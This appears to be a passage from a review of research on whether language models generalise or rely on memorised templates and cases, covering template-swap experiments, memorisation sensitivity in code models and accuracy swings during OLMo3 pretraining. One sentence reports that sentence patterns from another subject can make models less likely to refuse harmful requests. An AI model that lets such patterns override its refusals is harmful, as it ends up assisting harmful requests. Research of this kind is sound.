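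To test whether a model can learn to link a sentence template with a type of fact, the researchers built a training set in which the link was perfect. Each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own template. The facts came from a database based on Wikipedia and covered places, people, organisations and creative works. The wording was deliberately vague, so only the template indicated which type of fact was wanted. A sentence about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". A sentence about a genre used a different construction, with the phrase "in the most straightforward terms" between dashes.

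The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples, then asked them to complete sentences of five kinds:

- sentences with the training wording
- sentences with synonyms in place of some words
- sentences with opposites in place of some words, which reverses the meaning
- sentences with random words of the right types, which make no sense
- paraphrases that keep the meaning but change the template

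In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy with the template that belonged to that type of fact in training, and the second is accuracy with a template from another subject:

| Model size | Training wording | Synonyms | Opposites | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 93% → 42% | 91% → 40% | 90% → 41% | 24% → 25% | 53% → 44% |
| 7 billion | 92% → 51% | 91% → 43% | 90% → 49% | 22% → 27% | 75% → 63% |
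| 13 billion | 94% → 40% | 93% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 13% → 24% | 84% → 50% |

When a sentence followed the usual template, the models completed it with the same answer whether it stated the connection or denied it. Larger models handled paraphrases better but were no less affected by a template from another subject.

Accuracy fell to 24% or less on the sentences with random words, even though they kept the whole sequence of word types. The models must therefore have used more than the sequence, perhaps some of the actual words or the sentence's fluency.

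The vague wording also makes the drop between subjects hard to interpret. "Paris shares an established relationship with" could end in "France", "Europe" or "the Seine". During training, only the template indicated which answer was correct, so relying on it was reasonable. When the genre template appeared with a place name, nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer should be a country. The experiment shows that models readily learn to treat a sentence pattern as information about the subject, but not that they follow the pattern even when the words make the question clear.

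Shaib and colleagues therefore looked for the same link in models trained on real instructions. They used tasks from FlanV2, a large instruction-tuning collection that attaches a fixed set of templates to each dataset. OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on these tasks, judged whether tweets were positive or negative. On prompts reworded with synonyms, its accuracy was 85% for templates that counted as familiar and 48% for the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Not every model showed a large gap. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick scored 84% and 81%.

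But part of this gap comes from how the researchers sorted the templates. They couldn't check which templates a model had seen with which example, so they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if not. If a wording leads a model to a wrong answer for any reason, it will probably still do so after a word or two is replaced with a synonym. The model would then score lower on the unfamiliar templates even if it had linked no template to any subject.

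Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because they don't know whether these models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that sentence patterns from another subject can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Tracing answers back to training data

All these tests use a model's mistakes as evidence of what it relies on. Researchers can also estimate which training documents contributed to a particular answer. Each document shifts the model's weights in some direction during training. Researchers can compare that direction with the one that would make the answer more likely, and rank documents by how well the two match. This approximates the effect of removing each document, without retraining the model.

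*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that language models reason by drawing on procedures found in their pretraining data. If a model solves an equation by drawing on explanations of how to solve equations, rather than on copies of that equation, it is closer to the rule-based end of the scale. It still depends on its training text, as a person who learned a method from a book depends on the book. Only the removal test could confirm that the answer doesn't depend on particular worked examples.

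For many models, researchers can't see the training text at all. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for indirect signs of memorisation in eight openly available models that write or analyse computer code. They assumed that a model loses accuracy abruptly when someone slightly alters a problem it has memorised, and gradually when it has learned something more general. They reworded instructions, or gave the variables in a program random names, in steps of increasing strength. The score for each problem was the largest drop in performance from one step to the next:

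$$\text{sensitivity}=\max_k\,(m_k-m_{k+1})$$

where *m*ₖ is average performance at step *k*. If performance went 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35, for example, the sensitivity would be 0.45.

The results depended heavily on the task across 19 collections of problems. Every model had values below 0.3 for summarising code in English, while values for writing tests for a program were 0.4 to 0.7. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, well above the other models. QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most collections.

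StarCoder is known to have been trained on APPS, which fits the idea that it had memorised those exercises. But it was also trained on CodeContest, another of the collections, and its sensitivity was unusually high only on APPS. Training on a set of problems therefore doesn't always make a model highly sensitive on them.

Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two collections that many researchers suspect leaked into training data. It was 0.2 to 0.4 for Defects4J, a set of real bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair tasks, and below 0.1 for CVEFixes, a set of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns in these cases. They also suggest that a model that has seen the same example very many times may tolerate small changes to it but be unable to handle larger ones.

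Low sensitivity, like a narrow spread in T0's scores, can also mean that a model fails every version of a problem. The researchers acknowledge that high sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may fail a reworded problem because it knows too little about the subject. These scores are best read as measuring how much surface text affects a model's answers, whatever the reason.

### Switching back and forth during pretraining

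During training, OLMo3 models switched between doing a task and copying a pattern in the prompt, sometimes very abruptly. One example in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* uses easy sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, until a final sum such as 68−60 breaks the sequence. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, OLMo3-32B answered 81% of these final sums correctly. At 2.19 trillion it got 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it got 81.7%.

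Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, so the usual monitoring during training would not have revealed the collapse. One more training step made almost no difference to the answers, so a single bad step was not the cause. Averaging the weights of five versions of the model from different points in training reduced the swings but did not remove them.

The worked sums in this test fit two rules, "do the subtraction or addition" and "add one to the previous answer", as in the cue-conflict condition of the dax test. The wrong answer comes from the second rule rather than a memorised case, so the swings show how unstable a model's preference between two rules can be. This is slightly different from switching between cases and rules.

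A second test sets the prompt against something the model has memorised. The prompt shows dozens of film reviews with the labels reversed, so that good reviews count as "negative". A model that follows the prompt should reverse the label of the next review too. On one set of reviews, small models kept to the usual meaning of the words, while large ones often followed the prompt. Both behaviours came and went during training, but the correlation between two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, so the changes often didn't happen together.

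Larger models behaved more consistently across datasets, but even the 32-billion-weight model showed the same swings on harder tests. The researchers suspect that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that formed early in training, and that the text a model has recently trained on affects which kind it uses.

They tested the last part of this idea by training OLMo3-32B further on selected text. The model kept doing the sums or copying the sequence, depending on which it had done during the stretch of original training that the text came from. Randomly chosen text led to more swings between the two.

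The swings also had lasting effects. The researchers picked two versions of the model, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of training because it did well on their tests, and one saved after 4.9 trillion because it did badly. They then gave both the same extra maths training. On a set of difficult science questions, the earlier version scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%, despite having trained on more text.

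### Everything changed at once

It is unclear whether broader training explains the smaller gaps in stronger models. Wu and colleagues tested four models whose size, design and training data the developers had not disclosed. In the school maths tests, o1-preview differed from Gemma2-9B in its training text, in how OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and probably in size. Any of these differences could explain why it coped better with added conditions. The code models are closer in size, but they differ in training text and training method.

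The two sizes of OLMo3 come closer to a controlled comparison, but only of size. The swings during pretraining are more informative about task variety. The training text was in random order, so the mix of tasks stayed about the same on average throughout, yet accuracy on the interrupted sequence went from 81% to zero and back. Training on a very broad mix evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will settle on the task it is given.

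Broader training also makes the altered problems more familiar, because text that covers more tasks includes more base-8 arithmetic, unusual chess positions and maths questions with useless remarks. A model could therefore close the gap by learning a general procedure or by learning more cases of the altered kind, and its score would look the same either way. GPT-4's quick recovery in base 8 may come from learning more cases. The problem is worse for public tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues released their templates in 2024, so a later model that scores well on them may have been trained on them.

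Newly written problems avoid this for a while. LBPP, one of the collections that Djiré and colleagues used, has 161 Python programs written to be absent from existing training data when it was released in July 2024. But success on new problems wouldn't show which part of a model's training was responsible. The experiments that come nearest to isolating the effect of the number of tasks used much smaller models or far fewer tasks.
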